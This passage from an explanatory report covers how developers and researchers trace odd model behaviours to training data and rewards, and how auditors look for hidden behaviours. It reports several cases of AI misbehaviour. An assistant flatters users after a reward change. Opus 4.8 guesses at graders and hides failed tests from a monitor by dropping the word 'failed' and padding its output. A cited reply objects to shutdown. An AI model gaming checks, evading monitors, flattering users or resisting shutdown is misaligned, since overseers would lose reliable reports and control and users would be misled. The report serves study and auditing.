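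A low figure may also mean only that the search missed the prompts that trigger the fault. The search may have suited Tülu 3, an open model, best, because the list of features came from that model's training prompts. A high figure is good evidence of a fault, but the table is a weak basis for ranking the models.

The faults were repeatable. The team took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Most of the average failure rates were in the tens of per cent, and rewording reduced them only slightly. Failures became much rarer when the team added the long system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A customer who builds a product on the model without that prompt may therefore see faults that users of Anthropic's own app seldom meet.

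### Tracing a fault to its examples

To look for causes, the team needed a model with public training data. Tülu 3 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 post-trained by the Allen Institute for AI, which released all of the roughly 940,000 examples it used for supervised fine-tuning.

The team's second program, TURF, first has a language model write ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning. For a bad response, one language model describes it without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks out the features that make it bad. TURF then finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data most similar to those features and counts how many of their prompts fall in each group. The likely trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose group has the highest count.

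Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary questions with code when they were phrased formally. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matching descriptions came with prompts in "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in a single set of coding problems. A reader who checked that set would have found nothing wrong with any example, because the problem is visible only when the set is compared with the rest of the data.

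Some of these accidental cues lower test scores. In one set of mathematics problems, 23 per cent of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. Many of the set's answers call a Python algebra program that Tülu 3 can't run. When the team added LaTeX formatting to test questions without changing their meaning, the model called the program 50 per cent more often, made up the program's output and got more answers wrong.

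Matches of this kind show only that a cue and a behaviour occur together in the data. To test for a cause, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different examples. Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 prompts that train it to push back against users. About 250 ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response says that they didn't. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

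Removing these examples made the model deny true inventions less often, as did keeping them and adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the model still rejected over 90 per cent of the false claims, so it kept the intended skill. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts reduced the wrong denials further, so examples in other formats had also contributed to the fault.

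This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers changed the suspected examples and observed the result. The evidence applies to Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the model's accidental habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. The habits also appeared in the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. A similar set of corrections is a plausible cause of Claude's mistake about sums, but the paper doesn't trace that mistake to any training data.

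### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the probable cause of the model's sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, the company scores each response with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

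A small change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has 30 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.75 to 0.69. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

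Several checks failed to stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skill and behaviour, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small share of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, a signal OpenAI had just used to train the model.

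Expert testers came closest to catching the problem, as some reported that the model felt slightly "off", though their concern was more about its tone than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the metrics were positive, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the ratings are good.

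People could have predicted the direction of this side effect, since OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Predicting its size would have required testing the combined model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version that lacked the new signal.

### A reward that spread goblins

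A more trivial case has better evidence. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose.

ChatGPT's Nerdy style accounted for 2.5 per cent of its responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". It found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

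OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Developers also reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can reinforce a habit and pass it on. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

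OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its programming tool.

Comparing responses to the same task gives strong evidence that the reward favoured creatures. The evidence that this caused the wider habit is less direct, because OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward. A reward probably created the habit, and supervised examples may then have carried it into a later model, so a label such as "supervised" or "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to where a behaviour came from.

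### Why the known cases are a poor sample

A case becomes public only if someone notices the behaviour and the developer finds a cause and decides to publish it. A slight tendency to give worse advice to anxious people would be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count, and nobody knows how many such faults remain undiscovered or unexplained. We therefore can't tell from the published cases how often training has surprising effects, or what share of them developers can trace to a cause.

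All the causes described here were in post-training or seem to have been. Pretraining may cause just as many surprises, but their causes are more likely to stay hidden. Post-training data come in separate parts with known purposes, and developers can afford to remove one part and train again. Few can afford to do that with the trillions of tokens of web text used in pretraining.

Hindsight also makes the side effects look more predictable than they were. Before training, a person could have guessed that training for business might reward bluffing, or that training on approval might reward flattery, but they could also have listed many other plausible side effects that never appeared, such as stinginess or excessive caution. The developers did not publish a forecast before training in any of these cases. Companies could make future cases far more informative by recording the side effects they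 expect from each new dataset or reward, and by retraining a smaller model without the suspected dataset or reward when a model behaves unexpectedly.

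## Audits of finished models and their training data

After training, an auditor can search the training data for anything likely to cause problems, or test the model for problems and then look for their causes. Which approach is practical depends largely on the amount of data, which differs enormously between stages of training.

### How much there is to read

A pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion English words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to finish it. Two million fine-tuning conversations, at a minute each, would take about four years, but an auditor can read a random sample closely instead. If one conversation in a thousand has some fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty conversation and takes about 50 hours to read.

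Sampling works less well for rarer faults, and for faults that no single example shows. Tülu 3's 940,000 fine-tuning examples included about 250 that helped to make the model deny true inventions. A sample of 3,000 would have had only a 55 per cent chance of including any of them, and they were all correct, so none would have shown the fault on its own.

After reinforcement learning, an auditor can read the prompts, the scoring rules and the records of the model's attempts, if the developer has kept them. These materials show what the model did and what earned a reward, but they don't include a set of target answers.

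### Estimating which examples mattered

Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but this takes one training run for every example. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example z is

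I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the example z, and f is whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a worrying response. ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The more sharply it curves, the less a single example can move them. The formula estimates how far extra weight on z would move the parameters and how much that movement would change f. Removing z from a set of N examples should change f by about −I(z)/N.

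Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and answers every question with θ. Its training data are 100 numbers with an average of 50, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to 50. One of the numbers is 149. The gradient of its loss is 50 − 149 = −99, the curvature is 1, and f is θ itself, with a gradient of 1. The influence is therefore 99, so removing the number should lower θ by 0.99, to 49.01. Retraining on the other 99 numbers gives exactly 49.

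The estimate is this good because the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a lowest point, and many settings of its parameters may fit the data equally well. For such models, the formula describes the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model better than the effect of retraining it from scratch.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in earlier work. They treated the network's layers as independent and used EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two much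 smaller matrices. They also handled dozens of questions at once, since a training example's gradient is the same for every question.

One question was about an AI assistant that had refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with this reply. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" without a bishop. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

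This is evidence that the reply imitates stories, as the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment would suggest. But Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they analysed smaller models that had only been pretrained, while the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. Their results are some evidence of why the assistant could give such a reply, but little evidence of why it gave that reply instead of another.

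### How accurate the estimates are

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, checked four attribution methods against retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the predicted and measured effects on 50 test passages. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method put the effects in exactly the right order.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the data | Rank correlation |
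|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few copies of the model saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly perfect because it works backwards through every training step. Many developers of open-weight models publish only the final parameters, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves. They have to rely on the weaker methods for pretraining.

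Attribution has already helped trace a side effect of fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study of emergent misalignment in which a language model scored responses for misalignment, and the researchers estimated which training examples had made the high-scoring responses more likely. Removing those examples reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering the data with a leading classifier of harmful text. The researchers had to notice the misalignment first, but they did not have to know in advance what a bad example looked like, which helps when the examples look harmless.

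Quirke's team also fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on biology text and used MAGIC to find the tokens from which it had learned the most about the dangerous subject. Retraining without the top tenth of the tokens raised its loss on the test questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

Facts are harder to trace to training documents when many documents state them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents it had learned each one from. When only one document stated a fact, the attribution method EK-FAC ranked that document first 70 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated it, only 45 per cent of the 50 that EK-FAC ranked highest were correct. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10.

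Part of the problem comes from the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well enough that p is 0.99, the gradient of the word that states it is multiplied by 0.01, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens alone, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. A plain keyword search had also done well, but the invented facts contained unusually distinctive words.

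*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests influence functions more strictly. The researchers removed every example of a grammatical construction or a fact from a training set, then trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the first had learned it from those examples. They then checked whether influence functions identified the removed examples. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 per cent of the time.

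Not all of these misses are errors, because text about Polish history may help a model name Poland's capital even if the text never mentions Warsaw. But the misses mean that an auditor could read hundreds of top-ranked documents and still not find an explanation.

The computation required is a further obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four high-end processors. However, the paper's speed tests covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and a 10-trillion-token training set is about 38 million times as large.

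Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, trace a model's response to particular training examples without using gradients. They assign the training examples to overlapping random groups and, for each group, learn a small adjustment to the model's activations that imitates further training on that group. They then find the few examples that would best explain how the adjustments change the response. In their largest experiment, 1,000 groups covered 11.4 million examples. The method was more accurate than the strongest alternatives and over 12 times faster, but the largest model in the main pretraining tests had only 1.38 billion parameters.

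Confirming an attribution still requires retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for this retraining.

### Finding the same words in the training data

Searching for exact matches takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a response from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with all of that model's training data. The largest model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, of which only 1.6 billion come from post-training.

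The tool relies on an index that works like an alphabetical list of the text beginning at every position in the training data. One of the entries next to where a phrase would fall in this list shares the longest opening with it of any text in the data. For a response of about 450 tokens, the tool finds the longest matching passages, keeps the roughly 23 with the least common wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds.

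In one example, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a step in the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the post-training data.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause. The model might have written the same words without that document, because it had seen them in many others or because they are a natural way to continue the sentence. Many causes also leave no match, as with the lists of numbers that gave a model a preference for owls but contained no mention of them.

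A search for exact matches in the training data can miss even a slightly altered copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so the true source of a longer snippet no longer ranks first. TURF, the program that traced Tülu 3's habits, avoids this problem by matching descriptions instead of words. An exact match does prove that the training data contained the passage, which is useful for checking whether a test question had leaked into it.

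### Audits with a known answer

Researchers plant hidden problems in models to test whether auditors can find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way reinforcement learning scores responses, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access matters, but four teams with different members are too few to show how much, or whether the parameters or the data helped more.

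People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

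The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without seeing the training data. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also read the results of an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
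| Also write the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the tools in the last three rows, a second model supplied many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

The kind of training affected the agent's success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having the model continue plain text worked more than 80 per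 cent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because they reproduced text similar to those documents.

Models trained on demonstrations could also reveal their training data. One hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, even though training had computed the loss only on the assistant's words. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

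The agent sometimes reached the wrong answer even when it had good evidence. One model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries of the automated test described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

A newer agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but the task was otherwise easier than a real audit. The agent knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a side effect of a whole training run. In a real audit, nobody can tell whether an empty result means the model is sound or the search failed.

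### What a developer checks before a release

Developers can examine far more than outsiders can. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. An older model, Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

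In about 0.1 per cent of the training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It might choose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would check. It also sometimes recovered the reference solution from a project's stored history. Reading the training prompts would not have revealed either habit. But the review was incomplete, because measurements of the model's activations suggested that it sometimes considered the grader without writing about it.

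Anthropic also monitors how its staff use new models. In one session, a second model was checking the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work for failed tests. Opus 4.8 decided that the checker was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and planned to produce enough clean output that the earlier failures would fall outside those 400 kilobytes.

The third check was the automated audit described earlier, which covered about 2,600 sessions. The investigating model could write the system prompt, invent the results of the tested model's actions, and rewind a conversation to try again. Some sessions ran on real, isolated computers and continued genuine work by Anthropic's staff. These were harder for Opus 4.8 to tell from ordinary use than the simulated sessions were. The tested model still occasionally helped with extreme requests, including some about biological weapons.

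If a behaviour never appeared in 2,600 independent sessions, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.12 per cent of such sessions. But people wrote most of the 1,300 scenarios, so the estimate covers only the kinds of situation they thought of. Claude Mythos Preview also compared Anthropic's draft findings with the company's internal discussions, at Anthropic's request. It called the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that Anthropic had no test specifically for a model that games its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

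### What outsiders are told about the data

Outsiders can't use attribution on a closed model because they have neither its parameters nor its training data. In its account of Opus 4.8's data, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" and says that it removed duplicates, filtered the text with classifiers, and collected public web pages with a crawler that follows website owners' instructions. The account does not list the datasets or give their sizes.

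The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers the main public datasets, the types of licensed and private data, the most heavily used web domains, and any AI models that generated some of the data. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

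Such a summary would have revealed almost none of the side effects described in earlier sections. The reward that spread goblins and the thumbs-up signal that encouraged flattery are ways of scoring responses, whereas the template covers the content of training data. A few thousand examples of insecure code or outdated bird names would be included in a general entry for machine-written data, not listed separately. Because of subliminal learning, the most useful item for predicting side effects is probably the list of models that wrote training data, but outsiders would also need to know those models' traits.

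Side effects can be hard to spot even when a developer publishes everything. Anyone could download Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, but Murray and colleagues had to work back from the model's responses to find the causes of its odd habits, which they could not have done with only a summary of the data. If developers of closed models listed their post-training datasets and rewards, with the purpose of each, outsiders would at least have specific side effects to test for.
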